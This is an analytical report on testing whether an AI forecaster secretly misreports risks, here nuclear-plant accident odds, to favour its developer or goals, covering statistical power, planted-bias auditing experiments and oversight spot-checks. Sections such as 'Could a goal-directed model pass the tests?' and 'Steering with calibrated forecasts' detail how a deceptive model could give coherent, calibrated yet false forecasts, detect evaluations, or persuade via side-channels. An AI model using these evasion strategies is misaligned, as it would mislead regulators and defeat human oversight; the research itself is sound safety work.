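Even if the residuals come out in the predicted order, the cause could be slanted training text, which may describe the model's developer more favourably than the rival. To reduce this risk, the tester can invent a company with a full safety history and change only the sentence that names who receives its profits. If the model's contradictions change with the recipient, the most likely explanation is some preference about who gains.

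The test can't establish where the preference came from. Finke and Casper describe three possible sources of the partiality they found: the developer intended it, it was a side effect of training or instructions, or the model came to protect its developer as a goal of its own. Outsiders can't tell from the answers which of these is true, so Finke and Casper ask developers to publish how they shape their models' views of them.

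## How large a bias the tests can detect

If a model understates accident risks and makes no attempt to hide it, a tester's chance of noticing depends on the size of the understatement and the number of questions. A false positive occurs when a test flags an unbiased model, and a false negative when it passes a biased one. The power of a test is the chance that it flags a bias of a given size. Testers often accept a 5% chance of a false positive and aim for 80% power, so an unbiased model passes 95% of the time and a biased one 20% of the time. The earlier example, in which a pass raised someone's confidence from 50% to 83%, used these rates.

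### Counting accidents

Take a model that reports a 3% accident risk for plants whose real risk is 10%. Over 58 approved plants, a real risk of 3% would lead to about 1.7 accidents and a risk of 10% to about 5.8. The tester flags the model if there are too many accidents for chance to explain. If f is the reported risk and p the real one, the number of resolved cases the tester needs is roughly

n = [ (1.645 √(f(1 − f)) + 0.842 √(p(1 − p))) / (p − f) ]².

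The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% false positives and 80% power. The test is one-sided, meaning that the tester looks only for understated risks. If the regulator approves 60% of plants, the tester has to ask about more plants than will resolve:

| Reported risk, when the real risk is 10% | Resolved cases (normal approximation) | Questions | Resolved cases (exact binomial) | Questions |
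|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 58 | 97 | 66 | 110 |
| 8% | about 1,220 | about 2,035 | about 1,250 | about 2,080 |

The approximation is slightly optimistic because accidents come in whole numbers. With 58 cases, flagging the model at four accidents would give a false positive rate of almost 10%, so the tester has to set the threshold at five. That lowers the rate to 3%, but the power is then only 70%.

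*One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the general rule that the sample needed to detect an average error in a set of risk forecasts grows with the inverse square of the error. Detecting a bias half as large therefore takes roughly four times as many plants.

These figures apply when the tester knows the direction of the model's bias. Tests for miscalibration of any kind need far more data. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that detecting an error of 2 percentage points takes over 10,000 cases, and that with fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10 points can be detected. A one-sided test for a 2-point error needs about 3,900 cases, even when the events are close to 50% likely and chance variation is greatest. In the simulations of *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025), a test equivalent to one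 based on Murphy's miscalibration term detected the mildest error only about 60% of the time with 50,000 cases.

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable, because with a given number of cases even the best possible test can reliably detect only errors above a certain size. *T-Cal* (2022) frames the problem as finding that size. A tester who knows what kind of error to expect can still do better than a general test would. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) simulated errors that were linear in log-odds, and the test designed for linear errors had the most power.

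GPT-6 Astra was well calibrated in the 287-question test. With Astra's accuracy, a one-sided test on all 287 questions could reliably detect a lean of about 6 points. If only 30 of the questions involved an outcome that the model might favour, the lean would have to be about 19 points for the test to detect it reliably.

### Counting contradictions

In a coherence test, the uncertainty comes from the model's own answers instead of the luck of the outcomes. Potash measured how much residuals vary with the wording (noise) and from problem to problem (spread). To detect an average lean of δ in log-odds, a tester who asks each question once needs about

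n = 6.18 × (noise² + spread²) / δ²

independent items, where 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)². For a lean of 0.1, which is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, the figures from Potash give:

| Model | Items, one wording | Items, average of three wordings | Items in each group, favoured against unfavoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72 | 24 | 143 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 98 | 61 | 195 |
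| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 197 | 94 | 393 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 317 | 148 | 634 |

These estimates are rough. DeepSeek's spread could plausibly be 0.40 instead of 0.26, and the test would then need about 155 items instead of 98. Potash's prompts also supplied the evidence, and for six of the seven models the wording noise was higher with verbal evidence than with numerical evidence. Forecasts about real plants could be even noisier.

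Rewording an item reduces only noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the same point about sampling a model's answer to a test question several times. Once answers to the same question vary much less than answers to different questions, further samples add almost nothing. Opus had no measurable spread between items, so using three wordings cut the number of items needed by two thirds. For DeepSeek, the tester would need about 42 items even with unlimited wordings.

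The last column of the table matters most for finding a goal, because a model's answers can be biased for reasons unrelated to a goal. For example, Gemini's direct answers were 0.11 below its implied ones on average, but 0.32 below on claims with several parts and only verbal evidence. Comparing favoured with unfavoured outcomes takes about twice as many items in each group, since both averages are uncertain. Miller recommends comparing scores question by question where possible, which here means asking about the same safety file under two owners. If DeepSeek's contradictions on a file were the same whoever owned the plant, the variation between files would cancel out and about 111 pairs would be enough.

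Asking more questions doesn't correct a badly designed comparison. Cho and Koshiyama found that GPT-5.4's probabilities for success and failure added up to 106% on average in academic scenarios and almost 114% in scenarios about work projects. If a tester took the favoured outcomes from one subject and the unfavoured ones from the other, a larger sample would only make the tester more certain of a difference that has nothing to do with a goal. The 5% false positive rate applies only to models with no bias, so it doesn't cover models that are really predicting but make systematic errors like this one.

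When the comparison is sound, coherence tests can be much more sensitive than calibration tests. Suppose the model reports 8% instead of 10% for the accident risk after approval, and answers every other question honestly. Its figures then imply an overall risk of 5.6%, but its direct answer is 6.8%, so the residual is 0.21. With the noise and spread of Opus or DeepSeek, detecting this bias would take about 17 to 23 plants, compared with more than 1,200 for the calibration test.

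That advantage depends on the model's other answers staying honest. If its direct answer also moved halfway towards 5.6%, the residual would halve and the tester would need four times as many plants. If it moved all the way, no number of plants would be enough.

The scoring method also affects how small a bias a test can detect. Paleka and colleagues pass any set of answers with an arbitrage score below 0.01. Probabilities of 50% and 55% for an event and its negation score 0.0025, so a model could make this error in the same direction on every pair and pass every check. An average that keeps the sign of each error would reveal the bias quickly. Cho and Koshiyama's Skew score is such an average, and with 60 pairs of questions its 95% ranges mostly extended 2 to 3 points either way. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest bias of the 16 models in their main comparison, and even its range, 2.1 to 6.2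 points, excluded zero.

### Related questions and many tests

The formulas treat every question as independent, but accidents can share a cause. One faulty valve could affect all of a company's plants. In an extreme example from Paleka, Goel and colleagues, a hidden coin toss decides whether all the later coins land heads two thirds or one third of the time. Before seeing any results, the right forecast for each later coin is 50%. A tester who treats 100 of these coins as independent, and flags the forecaster at 59 heads or more, will wrongly conclude that an honest forecaster's probabilities are too low almost half the time instead of 5% of the time.

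If questions come in groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number of questions has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 plants per company and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the 58 cases become about 168 and the 1,220 become about 3,540.

Related questions are common in tests of language models. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, the typical chance error in a model's average score. Reaching the precision suggested by a calculation that ignored the shared passages would therefore take about nine times as many questions. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, repeated answers to one question need the same treatment. Three wordings of a question about one plant therefore count as one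 observation.

Coherence tests have this problem as well, because several checks can rely on the same answers. Potash's 83 comparisons came from only 57 problems.

Testing for many possible goals also requires more data. A tester who checks 20 suspected goals can keep the overall rate of false positives at or below 5% by allowing each test a rate of only 0.25%. The number of cases needed for the false 3% then rises from 58 to about 109, and for the false 8% from 1,220 to about 2,570. The coherence figures roughly double, and even with 1,000 suspected goals they would be less than four times as high. Writing suitable questions for every goal is harder than collecting the extra data, since questions about plants won't reveal a preference about elections.

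The tester could instead combine several tests into one. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* warns that this sacrifices some power against each kind of error to provide some power against all of them.

### Very small probabilities

The worst accidents are often the least likely, and calibration tests are weakest for unlikely events. A model that reports a 0.3% risk when the real risk is 1% understates it by the same factor as one that reports 3% when the real risk is 10%. But accidents are ten times rarer at the lower risk, so the tester needs more than 600 resolved cases to detect the error, instead of 58. There will never be enough plants to detect a bias of this size when the real risk is one in a million.

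A coherence test looks more promising because log-odds magnify differences between small probabilities, but they also magnify noise. Moving from 50% to 51% changes the log-odds by 0.04, while moving from 2% to 3% changes them by 0.42. A model that gives its answers in whole percentages could therefore produce large residuals through rounding alone.

Potash's figures for noise and spread don't cover this range. He used only problems in which the correct overall and hidden-cause probabilities lay between 10% and 90%, which would have excluded the plant's overall risk of 6.8%. He also treated any answer below 1% as 1% and any above 99% as 99%, which affected 7% to 10% of each model's answers. With that adjustment, a model that reported 0.1% instead of its honest estimate of 1% would leave no residual.

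### A bias on a few important questions

A model might report honestly on 99 plants in every 100 and misreport only the one that affects its goals. Averaging over all the plants shrinks the bias by a factor of 100 and multiplies the sample needed to detect it by about 10,000. A residual of 1.0 on one plant in 100 gives an average bias of 0.01, which would take about 7,100 plants to detect in a model as noisy as Opus. The calibration test would need more than a million resolved cases to detect a model that falsely reports 3% for one plant in 100.

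The problem is much smaller if the tester knows which plants to check. The tester would need about 5,800 resolved cases to get 58 of the suspicious kind, and could run a coherence test on just a few plants. Guessing correctly where the bias lies helps the tester far more than asking more questions.

Bengio and colleagues argue that, whatever causes the errors, lasting harm requires a structured pattern of errors on the questions that their guardrail depends on. A tester could therefore concentrate on questions where an error would make a dangerous action look safe. This works less well if one decision is enough to cause the harm.

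For a single plant, the tester can still average over many wordings of the questions. But with DeepSeek's spread of 0.26, even perfect averaging leaves an honest model with residuals of about that size, so the tester shouldn't flag a residual below about 0.43. A model that reported 6.2% instead of 10% would exceed that threshold only half the time. The test would catch the model four times out of five only if it reported less than about 4.8%. These numbers also depend on residuals following a normal distribution, which is doubtful for DeepSeek because its large residuals were concentrated in a few problems.

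### Experiments with planted biases

Researchers could check these calculations by training a model to favour an outcome and seeing whether the tests find the bias. No published experiment appears to have done this with coherence or calibration tests. Cho and Koshiyama come closest to measuring sensitivity, but they didn't create the biases they found, so nobody knows how many smaller ones they missed.

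Researchers have planted other hidden behaviours in models and measured how often auditors find them. In an auditing game that Samuel Marks and others ran in 2025, three of four teams identified a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models with 14 behaviours between them. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another is sceptical of laws regulating AI. The researchers trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B using sample conversations or invented documents, then trained the models not to admit it.

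The auditor, another model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With only ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a further model to write many openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51% for the easiest kind of training and 22% for the hardest.

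Behaviours that appear only in particular contexts were hard to find, much like a bias on one plant in 100. One version of the model that opposes AI regulation showed this mostly when someone brought up specific legislation. An auditor using only conversation identified it in 1 of 16 attempts, and tools that pointed the auditor towards the right subject raised that to as many as 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this until it had a tool that made the model write the user's messages, and the model then wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

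None of the tools in AuditBench checks whether probabilities are coherent or calibrated. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a normal model. A test of forecasts would need both the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

Such an experiment could use invented plants, each with a safety file and an accident risk set by the researchers. A program would use those risks to decide at random which plants have accidents, so it could generate as many resolved cases as the test needs. The researchers would train copies of a model to favour plants belonging to one fictional company, shifting forecasts by 0.1, 0.3 or 1.0 in log-odds. Some copies would shift every forecast about that company, and others only one in 100. Clean copies would train for just as long on neutral material. A separate team would choose its tests in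 advance and run them without knowing which copies were which.

With 20 copies at each size of bias, an observed detection rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Checking that clean copies fail only 5% of the time would take more copies, perhaps 100, for a standard error of about 2 points. Training this many copies may be practical, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted their behaviours by training small add-ons to the model instead of the whole network.

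The researchers should train the bias into only one kind of answer, the accident risk after approval, and then check whether the other answers change. If the overall risk stays the same, the contradictions should be about as easy to find as the formulas imply. If it falls as well, the model's answers have become wrong but consistent with one another, without anyone training them to be consistent, and only the calibration test or a comparison between owners could detect the bias.

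A test that succeeds in this experiment might still miss a bias that developed during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training like this changes a small, recognisable part of a model, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

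## Could a goal-directed model pass the tests?

If a model understates only the probability of an accident given approval, its answer will be inconsistent with the overall probability of an accident it reports. It can remove the inconsistency by understating the overall probability too. Its probabilities are then false but consistent with one another.

| Question about the plant | Honest | One false figure | Coherent misreport |
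|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accident given approval | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Accident given refusal | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Approval and an accident | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.018 |
| Accident | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.026 |
| No accident | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Approval given an accident | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 |

The numbers in the last column obey every rule of probability, so we can detect the misreport only by comparing them with outcomes. Over 1,000 such plants, the model would forecast 26 accidents, but about 68 would happen.

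So a model can steer without contradicting itself. Someone who trusts coherence tests can still argue that a coherent misreport is hard to maintain, because the tester can keep asking questions.

### Following a false answer into other questions

A model that gives a false accident risk must also give false answers about related events to stay consistent. Suppose that 90% of approved plants that have an accident make a large insurance claim, and that 5% of the others do too. An honest model gives an approved plant a 13.5% chance of making a claim, but a model that keeps its 3% accident risk has to give 7.6%. It also has to lower the chance of a failed inspection from 24% to 21.2%, since inspectors fail 60% of the plants that later have an accident and 20% of the rest.

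Claims and inspections do resolve, and an inspection can resolve years before an accident, but both are weaker checks than accidents. At the error rates used for the calibration tests, a tester needs about 58 approved plants to expose the misreport by counting accidents, about 150 by counting claims and about 1,360 by counting failed inspections. Three quarters of the plants that fail an inspection never have an accident, so the failure rate barely depends on the accident risk.

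The model can also bring its forecast for failed inspections back to the honest 24% by putting the share of safe plants that fail inspection at 22.9% instead of 20%. To catch this new false figure, the tester has to find out which of the inspected plants were safe, which again means waiting for accidents.

Figures the tester already knows leave the model less room to misreport risks. Suppose national records show that 6.8% of proposed sites have an accident, so the tester would notice if the model understated the overall risk. The model can still report a 3% risk after approval if it raises the reported risk after refusal from 2% to 12.5%, which makes approval look even better. But if the regulator refuses 400 of every 1,000 sites, the model would be forecasting 50 accidents at the refused sites, and about 8 would happen.

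When the tester can check some figures independently, the error shifts to the others. Linked questions therefore help most when all of them resolve. If some never do, a model that plans ahead can put the error in its answers to those.

### One false assumption can supply every answer

Ten yes-or-no events can combine in 1,024 ways, and a model that made up its false answers one by one would probably contradict itself before long. But it doesn't have to make them up separately. For any event Y at an approved plant, it can answer

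Q(Y|A) = 0.03 × P(Y|A and X) + 0.97 × P(Y|A and not X),

where P is the model's honest probability and Q is the one it states. The accident risk of 0.03 is the only false input. For the insurance claim, the formula gives 0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.05, or 7.6%. If the model leaves its answers about refused plants alone, everything it states comes from a single probability distribution. It will pass any coherence check, including those that the tester hasn't thought of yet.

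A model could get a similar result by answering as though the plant had a modern safety valve when it doesn't. Predictors often answer questions under suppositions, so this takes little more skill than honest forecasting.

New evidence makes the misreport harder to maintain. If the model starts from 3% and follows Bayes' rule, a failed inspection raises its estimate to 8.5%, and a second, independent failure raises it to 22%, compared with honest estimates of 25% and 50%. After enough failures, the regulator will refuse the plant anyway. To keep the estimate at 3%, the model has to understate how much a failed inspection should raise it. But the same inspectors visit other plants, so either the model gives false forecasts for those as well, or a tester can find that it treats identical inspections differently. The imaginary valve has a similar weakness, because an inspector may report that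 the plant doesn't have one.

If the questions are asked in separate conversations, the model also has to arrive at the same false assumption each time without seeing its other answers. If it assumes a 3% risk in one conversation and 5% in another, the overall risk is 2.6% in the first and 3.8% in the second, which is a residual of about 0.4 in log-odds. The model could avoid this by following a fixed rule, such as always dividing its honest odds by 3.6. Its false answers would then be about as consistent as its honest ones.

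In Potash's experiments, the best models were nearly coherent, while weaker ones contradicted themselves even on questions where they had nothing to gain. A weaker model probably couldn't maintain a detailed misreport, but a tester would also struggle to tell contradictions caused by misreporting from the model's ordinary inconsistency. The difficulty of keeping false answers consistent therefore offers some protection against weak models, but less against the capable ones that people would rely on for important forecasts.

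### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

If a coherent misreport can pass every coherence test, detecting it depends more on calibration tests. But a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about what it is forecasting. Foster and Vohra proved this for forecasters who randomise in *Asymptotic Calibration*, which came out as a technical report in 1991 and was published in 1998. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the result because it "cannot be true".

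Hart gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game. Each day, a forecaster states a chance of rain, and an opponent who controls the weather decides whether it rains. The opponent remembers every earlier forecast and wants to ruin the forecaster's calibration. Neither player sees the other's choice for that day until both have chosen.

Suppose first that the opponent has to reveal its method, including any coin tosses it uses. The forecaster can then work out the real chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest 10%. For example, it forecasts 70% whenever the chance is between 65% and 75%. Over enough of these days, luck is unlikely to move the share of rainy days by more than 5 points, so it will probably rain on between 60% and 80% of them, which is within 10 points of the forecast.

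So the forecaster has a good reply to any method the opponent might use, provided that it knows the method. Hart then applies John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which covers games with a limited number of moves in which two players have opposite interests and may choose at random. In such games, a player who can guarantee a result after learning the opponent's method can also guarantee that result without learning the method. The forecaster therefore has a single randomised method that stays calibrated against every opponent. This method uses only the record of past forecasts and weather.

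Hart's version guarantees an expected error of at most 1/N after N³ days, which means at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days and at most one point after a million. The proof shows only that a suitable method exists, but other researchers have written down methods that a computer could run.

The forecaster has to randomise because an opponent who could predict the forecast would make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 points. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out that the same thing can happen if the forecast becomes public before someone decides whether the event will occur. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a forecast that the plant's operators read in time to react.

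Checking calibration separately on different groups of days, such as odd and even ones, doesn't solve the problem. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can eventually be calibrated on every division of the days that a computer program could define from past events. A tester who sorts plants by owner, age or safety record makes divisions of this kind.

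### Sandroni's theorem and the ways around it

In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to almost any test based on forecasts and outcomes. His theorem covers tests that end after a fixed number of days and that a forecaster who knows the real probabilities would pass at least, say, 95% of the time. For every such test, some forecaster who knows nothing about the process can also pass 95% of the time, whatever the outcomes are.

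The proof uses the minimax theorem again. If the opponent announced how it would generate the weather, the forecaster could report those probabilities and pass, because anyone who knows them must pass the test. Choosing at random among several ways of generating the weather doesn't help the opponent, since a random choice among probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. The forecaster must therefore have a method that passes without the announcement. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because, as Foster and Vohra note, a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones.

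Researchers have found several ways around the theorem, each of which gives up one of its assumptions.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed in 2008 that if one of two forecasters knows the real probabilities, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed time. Feinberg and Stewart proposed checking each forecaster's calibration on the cases where its rival made a particular forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives every plant a 10% chance of an accident, while a rival gives half of them 4% and the rest 16%. If 16% of the plants in the rival's higher group have accidents, the first forecaster was wrong about those plants, even if it is perfectly calibrated overall. The weakness of comparing forecasters is that at least one must know the real probabilities. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none does, all of them can pass.

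Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein considered only processes that a forecaster can learn from data and eventually finish learning. The forecaster has to name a date by which it will be able to make sharp predictions about future frequencies. An informed forecaster passes this test, and an uninformed one can't be sure of passing. But if the real process lies outside the permitted class, an honest forecaster may fail. That could easily happen with accident risks that keep changing as owners, equipment and safety rules change.

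In 2006, Dekel and Feinberg designed a test that examines the whole forecasting method, including what it would have predicted after different events. Some tests of this type can reject an ignorant forecaster, though they may need an extremely long time to do it. Olszewski and Sandroni found that a test that uses only the forecasts actually made cannot reliably tell an ignorant forecaster from an informed one. With a language model, a tester can run a fixed copy on as many invented histories as they like, which is impossible with a human meteorologist.

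**Limiting computation.** Sandroni's theorem doesn't limit how much the ignorant forecaster can compute. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, constructed a test that exploits this. The test decodes the sequence of wet and dry days into a large number followed by a list of prime factors. The forecaster fails if the factors are correct and it had given them a very low probability. Someone who knows the real probabilities seldom fails, because events with very low probabilities seldom happen. An ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing only if it can factor any number that might come up. No one knows a fast way to factor large numbers, and much commercial encryption relies on this difficulty.

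Fortnow and Vohra's result shows that an ignorant forecaster can need a lot of computation to pass a specially designed test. But such a forecaster can still pass the ordinary calibration test with a fairly simple procedure. *Can theories be tested?*, by Chung, Lui and Pass, also proves an incompleteness theorem for one basic version of the problem with limited computation, so limits on computation don't make every kind of test reliable.

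These theorems show that a calibrated record doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything, but they don't show that training would produce a network that uses the method in the proof. A forecaster using that method sees the result of each forecast before making the next one, and adjusts to keep its record calibrated. A model can't do this if it answers several hundred questions in separate conversations and isn't given any of the outcomes. The method may also produce a poor Brier score, because a forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing dangerous plants from safe ones.

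The theorems also concern ignorant forecasters, whereas a goal-directed model may know the real risks very well. Such a model can pass a calibration test by reporting what it knows. The more important question is how far it can steer decisions and still pass.

### Steering with calibrated forecasts

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) answers that question for an expert who knows the real probabilities and profits more from some decisions than others. A decision-maker trusts the expert's forecasts as long as the past ones were calibrated, and the expert incurs a heavy penalty in any period when they weren't. The process being forecast has to be statistically stable over time.

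Jain and Perchet prove that, over the long run, the expert can distort its forecasts only by pooling, which means giving the same forecast to cases with different real probabilities. That forecast has to equal the average of those probabilities. In one of their examples, the real chance that a market is in its good state is always either 5% or 95%. A financial website earns more when its users stay to look for further information, so it publishes forecasts of 15% and 85% instead. When the real chance is 5%, the site forecasts 15% eight times out of nine and 85% the other time. It does the reverse when the real chance is 95%. The market then turns out to be in its good state in 15% of the cases where the site forecast 15%, so the site looks honest.

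Pooling can lead to many more accidents in the plant example. Suppose that half of 1,000 plants have an accident risk of 4% and half have a risk of 16%, and that the regulator approves any plant with a forecast of 10% or less. If the model forecasts honestly, the regulator approves 500 plants and about 20 have accidents. If the model forecasts 10% for every plant, its forecasts are still perfectly calibrated, but the regulator approves all 1,000 and about 100 have accidents.

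The model can even pass a calibration test while reporting the false 3%, if for every favoured plant with a real risk of 10% it also reports 3% for seven others with a real risk of 2% each. Among 800 such plants, there should be about 10 accidents at the 100 favoured ones and 14 at the other 700, for a total of 24, or 3%.

A model that has to stay calibrated still can't report 3% for every plant if the average risk is 10%, and it can't keep giving forecasts below the risk of the safest plants. It can understate the risk of some plants only by overstating the risk of others. A tester who checks the favoured company's plants separately would expose the scheme above, unless the company also owns enough safe plants for the model to offset the understated risks by overstating theirs. Pooling also makes forecasts less informative, so an honest rival would get a better Brier score. In the example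 with 1,000 plants, the expected scores are 0.0864 for the honest forecasts and 0.0900 for the pooled ones. Without a rival to compare against, the tester might conclude only that the model isn't very good at telling plants apart.

### Training a model to pass

Developers might try to remove contradictions by correcting a model's answers or training it on the tests. Paleka and colleagues tried correcting answers with a method they called ArbitrageForecaster. It takes a question, generates a logically related one and puts both to the underlying model. It then replaces the answers with the coherent figures that a trader would use to make the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the new figure for the original question. It can repeat the process on answers it has already corrected.

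Correcting a model's answers once doesn't guarantee that they're consistent. Suppose a model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a rewording and 70% for a rewording of that rewording. The correction uses the first two figures to change the first answer to about 55%. It uses the last two to change the second answer to about 65%, so the two answers are still 10 points apart.

In the experiments, which used GPT-4o-mini and up to four rounds of correction, the answers became more consistent on the rules the correction targeted. The improvement was greatest for negation, smaller for rewording and smallest for total probability. Correcting for negation and rewording together improved consistency on both. But the corrected forecasters weren't reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

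One would expect this if the correction removed contradictions without adding knowledge. The correction could make a biased model's answers worse. In the plant example, the direct answer for the overall accident risk is an honest 6.8%, while the false figure implies 2.6%. Averaging the two in log-odds gives about 4.2%, so the correction would move the honest answer towards the false one.

Training on coherence has the same flaw. A training procedure that penalises the gap between 6.8% and 2.6% can close it by raising the false 3% to 10% or by lowering the overall risk to 2.6%. Either change removes the whole penalty. If the model is disposed to keep the false figure, or if the overall risk is easier to change, training could turn a detectable misreport into a coherent one. Pressure towards the truth would have to come from scoring the model's accuracy on resolved questions.

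Paleka and his coauthors warn that a model could learn to satisfy a consistency measure without becoming a better forecaster. They suggest choosing the checks at random, or having a second model look for checks that the first will fail. Their results give some support to keeping a few rules out of training, since improvements on one rule didn't carry over to the others. But they corrected a small model from outside, without training it. Training a larger model on many rules might produce much more general coherence, which would also make the model better at giving false answers that fit together.

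### Spot-checks on a model that may expect them

Testers could also occasionally check a model's predictions against facts they know. Hubinger and colleagues call relying on such checks "highly fraught" if the model is already deceptive, and give four reasons.

One condition for these tests to work is that the model can't detect when a check is coming. A tester can partly address this by letting the model answer first and then choosing at random which answers to check, so the prompt can't reveal the choice. The tester can also write new linked questions after seeing an answer and put them to separate copies of the model. That would catch a model that prepares false answers only for the questions it expects, but not one whose answers all follow from the same false assumption. Random selection also can't hide that some questions will never resolve. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems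 have become able to detect some evaluations and adjust their behaviour, so a good result on a recognisable test is weaker evidence about ordinary use.

Even if the model can't predict which answers the tester will check, it can give a false answer and risk being caught. Suppose the tester checks 5% of answers and a check exposes a false one 80% of the time. Each false answer then has a 4% chance of exposure, and the risk is worth taking if the gain from going undetected is more than 1/24 of the loss from getting caught. After 50 false answers, there is an 87% chance that the tester has caught at least one. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch a model that misreports often than one that misreports a single, well-chosen answer.

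That matters because another objection is that checks help only if no single output can cause a catastrophe. If one false forecast is enough, catching the model afterwards is too late. A regulator can reduce this danger by refusing to act on any single answer and by finishing the checks before making a decision. Coherence tests are suitable because they can be run before outcomes are known. To detect a coherent misreport, though, the regulator would still need some independent evidence about the plant.

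Hubinger and his coauthors also worry about side-channels, meaning ways for the model to affect the world that the check doesn't cover. They don't give an example, but a written explanation could be one. A model might report an accurate 10% and add a paragraph that persuades the regulator to ignore it. Passing on only the number would prevent this, but it would also hide reasoning that might have helped the regulator judge the forecast.

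For these reasons, they would rather prevent training from producing a deceptive model than try to contain one. They still think some checks are worth making, even on predictions about worlds that will never exist. A tester can look for predicted events that don't fit what we know about how the world changes over time. Such a check could catch a forecast in which a plant opens a week after its approval, but it is unlikely to catch an accident risk of 3% that should have been 10%.

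Hubinger and colleagues place more hope in evidence from inside the model. They would like tools that could show whether a model has what deception requires, such as long-term goals and an understanding of its own situation. Such tools might also reveal an honest estimate that differs from the stated one. Paleka and his coauthors mention that Burns and others (2022) applied consistency checks to models' internal workings to find features related to truthfulness. A consistency condition alone can't distinguish what a model believes from a coherent story it is keeping track of, so researchers would need other evidence about what such a feature represents.

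This approach would work best on a model that calculates the honest 10% and then lowers it. A model that answers as though the plant had a new valve may never calculate the honest figure, and a model that learned 3% from slanted text contains no other estimate to find.
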